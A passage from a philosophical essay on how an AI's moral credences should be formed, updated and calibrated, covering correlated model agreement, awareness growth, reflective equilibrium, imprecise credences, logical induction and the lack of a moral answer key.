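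The method is more convincing when it lowers confidence, because contradictions show that a process makes mistakes whatever the moral truth is. Someone who can't tell a million from a billion will probably misjudge anything that depends on the difference. However, the seabird study asked people what they would pay, not what they thought was right.

### Are a model's intuitions evidence?

Suppose a language model reads about the man on the bridge and immediately responds that pushing him is wrong. Whether the model should treat this response as evidence depends on where the response came from.

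In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of 14 models and found patterns corresponding to five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. These patterns matched how people had labelled the moral content of Reddit posts, and changing a model's activity along them changed its moral answers predictably. The patterns emerged during pretraining, when a model learns to predict human text, and later training altered some of them.

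Developers then train models further on examples of the answers they want. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that this stage quickly sets the values a model expresses, and that the usual training on people's preferences between answers changes them little afterwards. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answered differently, and trained 11 copies of one model on different mixtures of the two answers. Among answers that matched either party's majority, the share matching the Democrats ranged from 0% to 99%, depending on the mixture. Smaller models that learned from other models also picked up their preferences, even when the training material contained no explicit opinion questions.

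A model's intuition that pushing is wrong is evidence only to the extent that the people who wrote its training text and chose its examples were responding to moral truth. The intuition still has some value, since it may reflect the opinions of a great many people, but it is closer to second-hand testimony than to a new observation. An AI that has already become more confident that pushing is wrong because most people think so should not become more confident again because it has the same intuition.

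### Does it help if several models agree?

Suppose an AI has a credence of 0.5 in a moral claim, and a witness is three times as likely to support the claim if it is true as if it is false. Support from one witness raises the credence to 0.75. Support from ten independent witnesses multiplies the odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and raises the credence above 0.9999. But if the ten witnesses are copies of one model that always give the same answer, the first answer determines the other nine, so they add no evidence and the credence stays at 0.75.

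Models from different companies fall somewhere between these extremes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a group of models is worth. If n models make errors with an average correlation of ρ, the effective number is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two responses, and their choices were compared with trusted labels. The models were right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models were equivalent to about 2.2. Asking another model still seems better than asking the same one again. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which used estimation questions, errors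 had a correlation of 0.91 between repeated answers from one model and 0.59 between different models.

If three models were independent witnesses of the kind described above, their agreement would raise a credence from 0.5 to 0.96. If they counted as only 1.4 witnesses, the credence would rise to about 0.82. This illustration is rough because the formula describes how much the models' average error rate varies, not how strongly a unanimous verdict supports a claim.

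None of these studies measured errors about moral truth, and it is hard to see how one could. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, gave 500 moral questions to people and models. Three leading models agreed with each other 91% of the time on average, compared with 88% for the people. The models also overlapped more in the moral principles they gave as reasons. They may agree because they are right or because they learned from similar text. Hossain and colleagues could separate shared errors from shared success because they had trusted labels, which nobody has for disputed moral questions.

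Agreement between models should count for more when they were trained very differently, or when their training would have led us to expect the opposite answer. If a model learned mostly from people who defend eating meat and still concluded that eating meat is wrong, its training would not easily explain the conclusion. The model might also give an argument that others had missed, which they could then assess directly instead of counting the model's answer as further agreement.

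## How should moral credences change on reflection?

People often change their minds about right and wrong without observing anything new. Someone may follow an argument, notice that two of her views conflict, or hear a thought experiment for the first time. Conditionalization is little help in these cases because it applies when a person becomes certain of a claim she already had some credence in, and it assumes she has already worked out everything her beliefs imply.

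### New cases and new theories

Vallinder illustrates this with a thought experiment that the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson published in 1971. You wake up connected to a famous violinist who has a fatal kidney ailment. The Society of Music Lovers has kidnapped you because only you have the right blood type, and your kidneys are now cleaning his blood as well as your own. He will recover if you stay connected for nine months, but he will die if you disconnect now. Thomson asks whether you are morally obliged to stay.

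Vallinder says that someone who has never heard of this case has no attitude at all to the claim that you must stay. She doesn't have a credence of 0.5 or an imprecise credence in it, and she hasn't suspended judgement, because that would mean she had thought about the question and failed to decide. She therefore has no old conditional credences in the claim that she could use to update. Coming to consider a possibility for the first time is called awareness growth.

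Awareness can grow by refinement or by expansion. In a refinement, a person divides possibilities she already recognised. For example, she may realise that "well-being" could mean either pleasure or getting what one wants, and split her credence in utilitarianism between the two versions. In an expansion, she adds a possibility outside all the old ones, such as a moral theory she had never thought of.

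The economists Karni and Vierø proposed a rule for both kinds of growth, which they call reverse Bayesianism. The ratio between any two old credences should stay the same:

P(A) / P(B) = P₊(A) / P₊(B),

where P is the credence before awareness grows and P₊ is the credence afterwards.

Suppose an AI has a credence of 0.6 in a theory on which eating meat is wrong because animal suffering matters, and 0.4 in a theory on which eating meat isn't wrong because we have duties only to people. The AI then learns of a third theory, on which eating meat is wrong because it shows bad character.

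| Credence in the new theory | Animal suffering matters | Duties only to people | Eating meat is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The ratio between the old theories is 3:2 in every row, so the rule allows the AI to give the new theory a credence of 0.1, 0.5 or almost anything else. Conditionalization would do worse, because the AI's old credences add up to 1. That leaves 0 for every other theory, and no evidence can raise a credence of 0.

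One solution is to reserve some credence for "none of the theories I have thought of". Many philosophers object that there is no principled way to decide how much to reserve. De Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that this objection fails. On her view, people who think of a new possibility are learning to distinguish things they had lumped together, so every expansion of the possibilities they consider is a refinement of the old ones. This explains where the new theory's credence comes from. But an AI that had reserved 0.2 would still have to decide how much of it to give to the new theory. Before it thought of that theory, it would also need some idea of how likely eating meat is to be wrong on theories it had never considered.

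### Should the old ratios stay fixed?

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that the ratio rule is not a general requirement of rationality. In one example, your partner says she will be working late, but that evening you see her enter your best friend's house. You conclude that they are having an affair. Then someone suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which hadn't occurred to you. It seems reasonable to lower your credence that they are having an affair relative to your credence that they are just warm friends.

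The same thing can happen in ethics. Suppose an AI has a credence of 0.6 in the doctrine of double effect and 0.4 in utilitarianism. It favors the doctrine mainly because the doctrine explains why pushing a man off a bridge seems worse than diverting a trolley. Then it learns of a rival explanation for the same intuition, that killing someone by direct physical force is especially bad. The AI might reasonably give 0.3 to each explanation and leave utilitarianism at 0.4. The ratio between the doctrine and utilitarianism would change from 3:2 to 3:4.

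Vallinder agrees that the ratio rule is probably too strong. He considers a weaker rule from Richard Bradley, which requires only that credences conditional on the old possibilities stay the same. But when the theories exclude each other, as in this example, Bradley's rule also keeps the ratios the same.

Thought experiments raise a more serious problem. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.7 that one person's right to life always outweighs another's right to decide what happens to her own body. This principle implies that you must stay connected to a violinist who needs your kidneys to survive, but when she considers the case, she is only 20% confident that you must. She can't keep both credences, because a principle can't be more probable than something it implies. The violinist case only divides up possibilities she already recognised, so if the ratios between her old credences stay fixed,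 her credence in the principle has to stay at 0.7. She would then have to be at least 70% confident that you must stay connected. If the rule of keeping these ratios fixed were correct, no thought experiment could count against a principle.

Vallinder notices a similar problem for someone who starts with judgements about cases and then thinks of a principle. He suggests two steps, in which she first makes room for the new claim without changing her old credences, and later reflects on how everything fits together and revises them, perhaps using Jeffrey's rule. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, also separates two stages but divides them differently. One first works out how the set of possibilities has changed, and then extends one's credences to it.

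Steele and Stefánsson reject the idea that a later step explains their examples, because such a step would be an odd, spontaneous change that is hard to justify. This seems less of a problem in ethics, where it can take a long time to work out what a principle implies. But no rule determines where the second step should end. The woman could lower her credence in the principle to 0.2, raise her credence that you must stay to 0.7, or move both to 0.4, and any of these would make her coherent. This difficulty is not limited to ethics. Pettigrew says in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* that philosophers who study credences have no satisfactory account of awareness growth in general.

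### Reflective equilibrium

Moral philosophers call the goal of this back-and-forth "reflective equilibrium". In the method, which John Rawls made famous, a person adjusts her judgements about cases and her general principles until they fit each other. Rawls recommended setting aside judgements that she makes hesitantly, when she is upset or frightened, or when she stands to gain. A Bayesian can keep the hesitant judgements and give them lower credences.

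In Vallinder's main example, a person judges that it was wrong to order steak for lunch, and that she would be obliged to save a child drowning in a pond. She wonders what these judgements have in common, and thinks of the principle that an option is permissible if and only if it maximises total happiness. Later she hears about a surgeon who could cut up one healthy person and use the organs to save five others. Her principle seems to require the operation, but she judges that it would be wrong, so she has to reconsider. Both the principle and the surgeon case were new to her, so a Bayesian account needs awareness growth.

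Vallinder says a person with all-or-nothing beliefs is in reflective equilibrium when those beliefs are consistent and one principle entails and explains all her judgements. He requires less of someone with credences, because she may not be certain of any principle. Her credences must cover both principles and cases, and they must be coherent or, if they have gaps, it must be possible to fill those gaps coherently.

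This condition for equilibrium is easy to satisfy. Vallinder points out that someone could be in equilibrium with her credence divided evenly among ten very different theories. One could also require that she have a high credence in some theory, and that it would stay high if she learned various other things. Even that wouldn't exclude absurd principles, such as one on which murder is wrong except on days of the month divisible by five. He thinks we should use moral argument, not a formal account, to exclude these.

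Dellsén's *Probabilifying Reflective Equilibrium* describes equilibrium as a match between a person's credences and the claims she accepts, where accepting a claim means being willing to use it as a premise. On this account, she should accept whatever follows from the most probable comprehensive theory, which guarantees that the claims she accepts are consistent. But suppose she has credences of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 in three such theories, and eating meat is permissible only on the first. She then accepts that eating meat is permissible while being 60% confident that it is wrong. This rule may be sensible for developing a theory, but it seems a bad one for deciding whether to eat meat.

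### Do people with the same evidence end up agreeing?

Reflection also has to start from some initial credences. Bayesians call the credences a person has before receiving any evidence her priors, and they disagree about which priors are reasonable. According to the principle of indifference, she should give equal credence to possibilities when she has no reason to favour any of them. If she is choosing between utilitarianism and Kant's theory, each gets 0.5. But if she has thought of three versions of utilitarianism and counts them separately, each of the four theories gets 0.25, and her total credence in utilitarianism is 0.75.

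Priors would matter less if people with enough shared evidence always ended up agreeing. Suppose Ana is 90% confident that eating meat is wrong and Ben is 10% confident. They agree that some kind of evidence is three times as likely if eating meat is wrong as if it isn't. Five independent pieces of this evidence multiply each person's odds by 3⁵, or 243. Ana's credence rises above 99.9% and Ben's to 96%, so they nearly agree.

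This works only because they agree about how strong the evidence is. Suppose the evidence is people saying they feel guilty about eating meat. If Ben thinks such guilt only reflects how people were brought up, his credence will stay at 0.1 however many people report it.

Vallinder describes a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. It concerns two people who observe the same endless sequence and update by conditionalization. If they assign zero probability to exactly the same things, both will be certain that their probabilities will eventually become arbitrarily close. Vallinder notes that they might be certain of this and still be wrong, and that real people never receive endless evidence. Ethics adds a further problem, because the theorem is about predicting the sequence itself. Two people could come to agree perfectly about how many people will report guilt next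 year and still disagree about whether guilt is a sign of wrongdoing.

### Why very imprecise credences hardly move

If we can't justify any particular priors, it may seem more honest to use the set of all probability functions compatible with the evidence, as the philosopher James Joyce argues. But this can make learning impossible, a problem called belief inertia.

Joyce's example is a coin of unknown bias. Someone who knows nothing about the coin starts with a set of probability functions whose values for heads on the next flip cover the whole range between 0 and 1. After seeing 500 heads and 500 tails, she should be confident that the coin is close to fair. But a thousand flips barely change some of the functions in her set. One might start with a probability of 0.94 for heads, equivalent to having already seen 9,400 heads in 10,000 flips, and still be at 0.90 after the thousand flips.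 Others change even less, so the whole set still covers every value between 0 and 1.

Joyce accepts this result for the coin, arguing that someone who knows nothing about its bias also doesn't know how to learn from the flips. Vallinder argues that the problem is much more widespread, because on Joyce's view people would have maximally imprecise credences in almost every claim that their evidence doesn't logically settle. Narrowing the initial range doesn't necessarily help. If all the functions start between 0.1 and 0.9, the set can still cover that whole range after any number of flips.

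For example, suppose an AI has a set of credence functions whose credences that eating meat is wrong range from 0.2 to 0.8, and ten independent witnesses tell it that eating meat is wrong. On some of these functions, each witness is three times as likely to say this if it is true as if it is false, so those credences all rise above 0.999. On others, moral testimony is no evidence, so those credences do not change. The AI's credences now range from 0.2 to almost 1, so they are less precise even though all ten witnesses agreed.

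Vallinder concludes that imprecise credences are permissible but don't have to include every credence function compatible with a person's evidence. If the AI leaves out the functions that treat testimony as worthless, it can learn from the witnesses. However, its evidence doesn't rule out those functions, and another reasonable AI might keep them.

### A comparison with unproved mathematics

Mathematicians also change their credences by thinking. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If this is true, it follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. But someone who hasn't calculated the digit can reasonably be unsure. The same problem came up for moral claims, which also seem to be necessarily true or necessarily false.

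Garrabrant and colleagues treat each mathematical sentence as a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner's probability for the sentence is the price at which it will buy or sell the share. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction proves one theorem after another. The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no trading strategy that a computer can run in polynomial time can make unlimited profits from it over time while risking only a limited amount. This is a weaker version of the requirement to avoid Dutch books, because it allows traders to make limited profits from the reasoner's mistakes.

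For example, suppose the reasoner prices "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents for every large n. A trader could keep selling it these shares. About one in ten would turn out to be worth $1, so the trader would make an average of 20 cents per share, and its total profit would grow without limit. To prevent this, the price has to approach 10 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets their criterion, and prove that its probabilities become coherent in the limit. They describe it as theoretically interesting but impractical, because it uses resources inefficiently and may take an extremely long time to reach good probabilities.

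Some moral reflection fits this model well. The woman with a credence of 0.7 in the principle about the right to life, and 0.2 in what it implies about the violinist, has made a logical mistake that a trader could exploit. The trader sells her a share in the principle for 70 cents and buys from her a share in the implication for 20 cents, making 50 cents. The trader owes her $1 only if the principle is true, and in that case the implication is also true, so she owes the trader $1 too. The trader therefore profits whatever the truth about the violinist.

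However, the trader who sells shares in the digits of π depends on someone eventually calculating them. As *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explains, a logical inductor gives more weight to algorithms that have done well so far, so it needs a record of which sentences turned out to be true. When Yitang Zhang proved a result about the gaps between primes, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to raise their credence in the related twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. A proof of the conjecture itself would make a share in it worth $1. No comparable event seems likely to settle whether eating meat is wrong.

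A logical inductor gives probabilities even to mathematical sentences that can never be proved or disproved. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that it does this by considering the combinations of truth values that are consistent with what has been proved so far. If a proof shows that two sentences can't both be true, one share in each is worth at most $1 in total. Moral claims could get probabilities in the same way, but the market would do little more than make those probabilities coherent. It would correct the woman's credences of 0.7 and 0.2, but nothing would favor 0.2 for both claims over 0.7 for both. We could declare some moral claims settled, such as that torture for fun is wrong, and let the market learn from them, but it would then learn to predict the opinions of whoever chose those claims.

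### What "updating" means for a language model

A language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed during a conversation, and only its input text changes. We can still test whether its answers change as conditionalization requires. In one conversation, someone could ask the model how likely it is that eating fish is wrong if fish feel pain. In another, they could tell it that fish feel pain and then ask how likely it is that eating fish is wrong. If nothing else differs, the two answers should match. Any change in the model's answers usually lasts only for that conversation, because a new one starts from the same weights, unless the developer has given the model a way to remember old conversations.

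A model trained on a wide range of text has probably already encountered the violinist case, so a user's mention of it does not produce awareness growth in quite Vallinder's sense. But the model may have answered a question about the right to life without considering the case, and may change its answer when a user mentions it. The same can happen when a model reasons at length before answering. It receives no new information from outside, so this is more like calculating a digit of π than making an observation. A model might also change its answer just because the user keeps insisting, although repeating a claim gives it no new reason to believe the claim.

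Developers train a model by adjusting its weights to make certain outputs more likely, and nothing ensures that its moral credences change only as much as the evidence supports. For example, Liu and colleagues trained models on mixtures of Democrats' and Republicans' answers, which would have shaped the models' preferences in the same way whichever party was right.

In some ways, training is more like choosing a model's priors than updating them. It affects the credences the model starts each conversation with and how much weight it gives to intuitions, testimony and arguments. Two models with different training could read the same arguments about eating meat, update coherently on each one, and still disagree.

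## Can moral credences be calibrated without an answer key?

If two coherent AIs disagree about the weather, we can compare their records. An AI whose 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time deserves more trust than one whose 70% forecasts come true half the time. We can't check moral credences this way because nobody has a list of correct answers.

### Measuring calibration when the answers are known

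To measure a language model's calibration, researchers ask it many questions with known answers, sort its answers into bins by confidence, and work out what share of each bin is correct. Suppose a model gives these credences to 100 factual claims:

| Credence | Claims | True claims | Share true | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 40 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 25 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

A calibration curve plots the share true against the credence. A perfectly calibrated model's curve follows the diagonal. This model's two points both lie below it, so the model is overconfident. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the number of claims in each bin:

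ECE = Σ (n_k / N) × |c_k − o_k|,

where bin k contains n_k of the N claims, c_k is their credence, and o_k is the share of them that are true. Here the ECE is 0.1.

The average Brier penalty, which measures accuracy, splits into three parts:

Brier penalty = Σ (n_k / N)(c_k − o_k)² − Σ (n_k / N)(o_k − ō)² + ō(1 − ō),

where ō is the share of all the claims that are true. The first part is the calibration error, with the gaps squared. The second is resolution, which is large when some bins contain mostly truths and others mostly falsehoods. The third depends only on the choice of claims. For this model the penalty is 0.01 − 0.0225 + 0.2275 = 0.215. If it lowered its credences to 0.8 and 0.5, it would be perfectly calibrated, and the penalty would fall to 0.205. Its resolution would stay the same, because the correction doesn't help it tell true claims from false ones.

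Calibration without resolution is easy to achieve, even in ethics. Someone who assigns 0.5 to every moral claim and to its negation is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one claim in each pair is true. But these credences have zero resolution, meaning they don't distinguish true claims from false ones, so they don't help someone decide whether to eat meat.

The philosopher and statistician Teddy Seidenfeld argued in the 1980s that calibration is a poor standard even when the answers are available. One of his criticisms is that it gives forecasters a reason to hedge over a short run. Suppose a forecaster is 90% confident of rain on each of ten days and 10% confident on each of ten others. If he reports those numbers, he should expect an ECE of about 0.07, because small samples rarely match the probabilities exactly. If he says 50% every day, he should expect about 0.05. Hiding what he knows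 improves his expected calibration but raises his expected Brier penalty from 0.09 to 0.25.

Seidenfeld also thinks that long-run calibration can't settle disagreements between coherent forecasters. The statistician Philip Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that a coherent Bayesian expects to be well calibrated. Two such forecasters who learn the outcomes as they go can disagree about tomorrow's weather while each is almost certain of being calibrated in the end, so neither's confidence is a reason to prefer their forecast. Dawid thought his theorem had "destructive implications" for the theory of coherence. In ethics, forecasters lack even this assurance of calibration, because it depends on learning the outcomes.

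Seidenfeld warns that a calibration survey is useless unless we consider how its questions are connected. If the answers to a hundred questions about eating different animals all depend on whether animal suffering matters, the questions are not a hundred separate tests.

### Why there is no answer key

A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained. After someone eats a steak, we can observe that she feels guilty or that her friends disapprove, but we have no observation that both sides of the debate over eating meat would accept as showing whether she did wrong.

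There are also too few independent moral claims to check calibration by counting how many are true. Mahtani (2014), in *Michael Caie's 'Calibration and Probabilism'*, gives the example of having a credence of 1/4, for each card in a pack, that it is a diamond. These credences are calibrated over the whole pack because a quarter of the cards are diamonds, but for one card alone the share of true claims is either 0 or 1. A credence in utilitarianism faces a similar problem because it concerns a single claim.

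Collecting more claims helps less when the claims depend on each other. If an AI has a credence of 0.7 in each of n independent claims, the share that are true will typically differ from 0.7 by about √(0.7 × 0.3 / n), which is 0.14 for ten claims and 0.05 for a hundred. Few people could name a hundred basic moral principles that are independent of each other. Judgements about particular acts are much more numerous, but many of them depend on the same principles. If an AI is 70% confident that it is wrong to eat each of a thousand kinds of animal, and all these claims depend on one principle, then either all of them are true or none are. The ECE will be 0.3 or 0.7, even if 0.7 was a reasonable credence.

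Someone also has to decide which moral claims to mark as true. Suppose an AI gives 0.9 to ten claims that various uses of animals are wrong. A vegan marks nine of them true and a farmer marks two. The AI's ECE is 0 by the vegan's answers and 0.7 by the farmer's. These scores show only whose views the AI's resemble. Machidon and colleagues compare people with language models using the majority's answers as a practical reference point, and say explicitly that these answers are not moral ground truth.

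If moral claims are true or false, an AI's credences in them are well or badly calibrated whether or not anyone can check. Checking is difficult, and every method compares the credences with something easier to observe than moral truth.

### Majority opinion and expert opinion

The most common substitute for an answer key is majority opinion. If an AI is calibrated in this sense, the majority accepts about 70% of the claims to which it gives 0.7. This measures how well the AI predicts majorities, and even for that purpose it works badly when people are divided. Suppose 60% of people say each of ten acts is wrong, so the majority answer is always "wrong". An AI that gives 0.6 to each act matches public opinion exactly but has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.4, while an AI that is certain all ten are wrong has an ECE of 0. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026)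 cites an argument by Baan and colleagues against using standard calibration measures when people disagree about the answers.

Researchers can avoid this by scoring the AI against every individual answer, so that 0.6 is correct when 60% of people say "wrong". But then 0.6 is the probability that a randomly chosen person would say "wrong", and an AI could give that number even if it were almost sure that the act is wrong.

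Scoring an AI's moral credences against majority opinion treats every departure from the majority as a mistake, so it could never show that the majority was wrong, as majorities have been in the past. In a society where 90% of survey respondents think slavery is permissible, an AI calibrated to their answers would have a credence of 0.9 that it is. If slavery is wrong, that AI's Brier penalty is 0.81, compared with 0.01 for an AI that is 90% confident slavery is wrong. Yet the second AI would look badly calibrated when scored against the survey.

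The survey would probably also leave out enslaved people. Choosing whose answers to count is partly a moral decision, as *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) acknowledges in a study of how people rate the severity of cyberbullying. Its calibration method brought one model's predictions closer to both men's and women's ratings, but hardly changed the difference in fit between the two groups.

Majorities can also grow without anyone hearing a new argument. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, asked 2,159 people to judge personal disputes from an internet forum. Some of them then saw what share of the forum's users had agreed with them, but not the users' reasons. This group changed their verdict or became less confident in 15.9% of cases, compared with 5.3% in a control group. If people treated an AI's forecasts of majority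 opinion as moral advice, the AI could help create the majorities it was predicting.

An AI calibrated to the opinions of moral experts could adopt their mistakes. Moral philosophers spend years looking for inconsistencies and hidden assumptions, and they know objections that most people have never heard. But Aristotle, for all his skill in argument, defended slavery, and an AI calibrated to his opinions would have made the same mistake. Moral experts are also harder to choose than weather forecasters, whom we can judge by the accuracy of their past forecasts, because moral experts earn their standing through training and reputation, which depend largely on the opinions of other experts.

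*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) criticises tests that compare a model's reasoning with that of ethicists, because they assume a human standard of correctness that doesn't carry over to settings where people hold different values. Using other AIs as the experts is cheaper but no more independent, and *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) compares it to students marking each other's homework. Experts are more useful for finding factual mistakes and bad inferences in a moral argument, since others can check those without agreeing on the conclusion.

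### Training models to match people's answers

Several research teams have measured how well language models match human moral judgements and tried to improve the match. In October 2024, Senthilkumar, Balasubramanian and colleagues published an early example, *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity*. They used stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and pairs of actions from which paid online workers had chosen the less ethical one. They measured the probability that each model gave to each answer, then trained three small models on examples of people's answers.

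One of their measures was cross-entropy, a penalty based on the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to people's answers:

| Model | Paired actions, before training | After | Reddit stories, before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 0.732 | 0.699 | 0.697 | 0.650 |
| Mistral | 0.709 | 0.700 | 0.670 | 0.665 |
| Llama | 0.743 | 0.684 | 0.853 | 0.601 |

Training reduced every penalty. But if the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual for cross-entropy, a model that answered 50% to every question would score 0.693. On the paired actions, all three models did worse than that before training, and two still did afterwards. A second measure, which compares a model's answers with the whole distribution of people's answers, improved more, by 24% to 32% on the stories. Larger models were not necessarily better on this second measure. GPT-4o, tested without this training,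 had a lower cross-entropy on the paired actions than any of the small models had before training. But it scored worst on the second measure, because it tended to put about 90% on one answer whatever the case.

One pair was posting amateur work on a piano forum and being angry at a boyfriend for not trusting you about where you are. About 80% of people thought the anger was less ethical. Mistral gave a 95% probability that the piano post was less ethical, while GPT-4o gave 99.8% to the anger. GPT-4o agreed with the majority, but its probability didn't reflect that about a fifth of people disagreed.

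Those models are now long out of date, but later studies found similar problems. For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 51,776 judgements about 1,618 dilemmas from the same Reddit forum. They compared how often people judged an action acceptable with how often a model did when asked repeatedly. For the best single models, the two rates differed by 25 percentage points on average. The difference was small when nearly everyone agreed, but rose to about 34 points when people were almost evenly split, because the models often kept giving the same answer. Prompting models with values that people often mention when discussing similar topics improved the match by 64.3%.

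Matching people's overall level of doubt is easier than matching what they have doubts about. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) described two patients who needed the same kidney, and let people and models choose one of them or flip a coin. They trained four models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. The models never chose the coin before training but often did afterwards. However, over 60% of their coin flips came in cases where people had chosen a patient, and they did not flip in over 75% of the cases where people did.

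A model that matches people's answers on some cases can also fail to match them on new ones. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small model on American opinion polls, which brought its answers closer to the public's on questions it hadn't seen. The improvement on other topics depended on how closely they were related to those in the training data. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas about breaking moral rules and then changed the details. People became most willing to break a rule when doing so would help someone close to them, such as a family member. Most models changed their answers the most when the text spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule. Models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not reliably react like people to the changes.

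Better training may well solve these problems, but an AI that forecasts moral opinion accurately could still be wrong about morality. If 70% of people say eating meat is permissible, the AI should have a credence of 0.7 that the next person it asks will say so. The survey should affect its credence that eating meat is permissible only if it thinks people's opinions are evidence of what is moral. An AI that answers moral questions could report both credences.

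### Clear cases and other subjects

We might instead test an AI on moral claims that almost nobody disputes, such as that torturing people for fun is wrong, and hope that good calibration there extends to harder cases. In *ProMoral-Bench*, Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues (2026) asked four leading models from 2025 for moral verdicts and their confidence in them, using ten styles of prompt. With each model's three most accurate prompts, the ECE was between 0.03 and 0.09 on short scenarios with fairly clear answers, and between 0.10 and 0.44 on disputes from the Reddit forum.

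The models may be overconfident about contested cases, or the forum's verdicts on those cases may often be mistaken and the models may have been right to be confident when they disagreed. The scores can't distinguish these explanations. Thomas and colleagues themselves say that such tests measure agreement with the labels, not whether a model's judgements have a moral basis.

Clear cases also test only the ends of the calibration curve. An AI should have a credence close to 1 that torture for fun is wrong, but getting such cases right is little evidence that its credences of 0.6 are well calibrated. And a case may seem clear only because everyone shares the same mistake, as when many people in the past thought slavery was clearly permissible. Clear cases are more useful for ruling AIs out than for showing that they are well calibrated. If an AI has a credence of 0.4 that torture for fun is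 wrong, we have good reason to distrust its other moral credences.

Calibration could also carry over from subjects with known answers. Sinhababu proposes something similar when he judges how reliable a way of forming beliefs is about morality by how reliable it is about other things. If an AI is right only 80% of the time when it claims to be 90% sure about history or medicine, perhaps we should lower its moral credences too. Its record on those subjects would measure a general habit of overconfidence.

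But overconfidence varies. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time, and that they were more overconfident on harder questions. A correction based on average questions would therefore be too small for hard ones. Researchers can tell how hard a history question is from how often people or models get it wrong. They can't measure the difficulty of a moral question this way, so they don't know how large the correction should be.

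Schoenfield (2015), in *A Dilemma for Calibrationism*, examines the more general view that people should match their credences to how reliable they expect to be, and argues that one version of it has implausible consequences. An AI that set its moral credences using only its record in other subjects would have no way to separate its good moral conclusions from its bad ones. If it expected to be right about 70% of the time, it would give 0.7 to each conclusion, whether the argument for it was strong or weak.

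### Waiting for a better judgement

We could compare an AI's moral credences with what it will think later. An AI would be calibrated in this sense if, after long reflection, it accepted 70% of the claims to which it had first given a credence of 0.7. Researchers could test this now by asking for a quick answer and then asking again after the AI has considered the best arguments on each side. The test would measure how well the AI predicts its own opinions, so an AI that started out certain about every claim and never changed its mind would score very well.

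This comparison is more useful as a test for bias. If a coherent AI expects to update by conditionalization, its current credence should equal its expected later credence. For example, it can have a credence of 0.7 now if it thinks reflection is equally likely to raise it to 0.9 or lower it to 0.5. Suppose that across many separate questions the AI's credences start at 0.7 and average 0.85 after reflection. Its first answers probably leave out considerations that it could have anticipated. But the reflection may also be biased, if the AI tends to generate arguments for its first answer. Other people's confidence can have a similar effect. Chen and colleagues found that people were less likely to weaken their judgements when they saw that others on their side were certain. They note that this could help a minority resist pressure but could also protect mistakes.

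An AI could also try to predict what later generations will think, which avoids treating today's majority as infallible. In a society that accepted slavery, an AI that predicted its abolition and later condemnation would have done better than one that repeated public opinion. Researchers could test this approach by training a model only on texts written before 1800 and asking it which common moral views people would give up. However, they would have to score its predictions by today's views, which may also be mistaken.

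Like Bentham's apparent successes, correct predictions of later opinion are evidence of calibrated moral credences only if people are learning about morality. Someone could correctly predict that a propaganda campaign would succeed without learning anything about right and wrong. An AI that advised millions of people could also influence the opinions it was trying to predict. And the results would come too late for anyone who has to decide now whether to rely on the AI's credences.

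### What an AI can aim for

If there are moral truths, it makes sense to want an AI's moral credences to be literally calibrated. But developers can't train an AI directly for this, or tell whether they have achieved it, because every available score measures something else. Anthropic compares ethics to open questions in physics and unsolved problems in mathematics when it describes the "calibrated uncertainty" it hopes Claude can have. Experiments and proofs eventually settle many of those questions, but nothing similar happens in ethics, so the phrase is best understood as the weaker aim of avoiding clear overconfidence and having credences that respond to reasons.

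The kind of disagreement that Sinhababu discusses can reveal overconfidence even when nobody knows who is right. If people divide 60 to 40 over whether eating meat is permissible, and each is 85% confident, at most 60% of them can be right, so the group is overconfident by at least 25 percentage points. This assumes they are all answering the same question. It doesn't show which of them should be less confident, and it can't reveal a mistake they all share.

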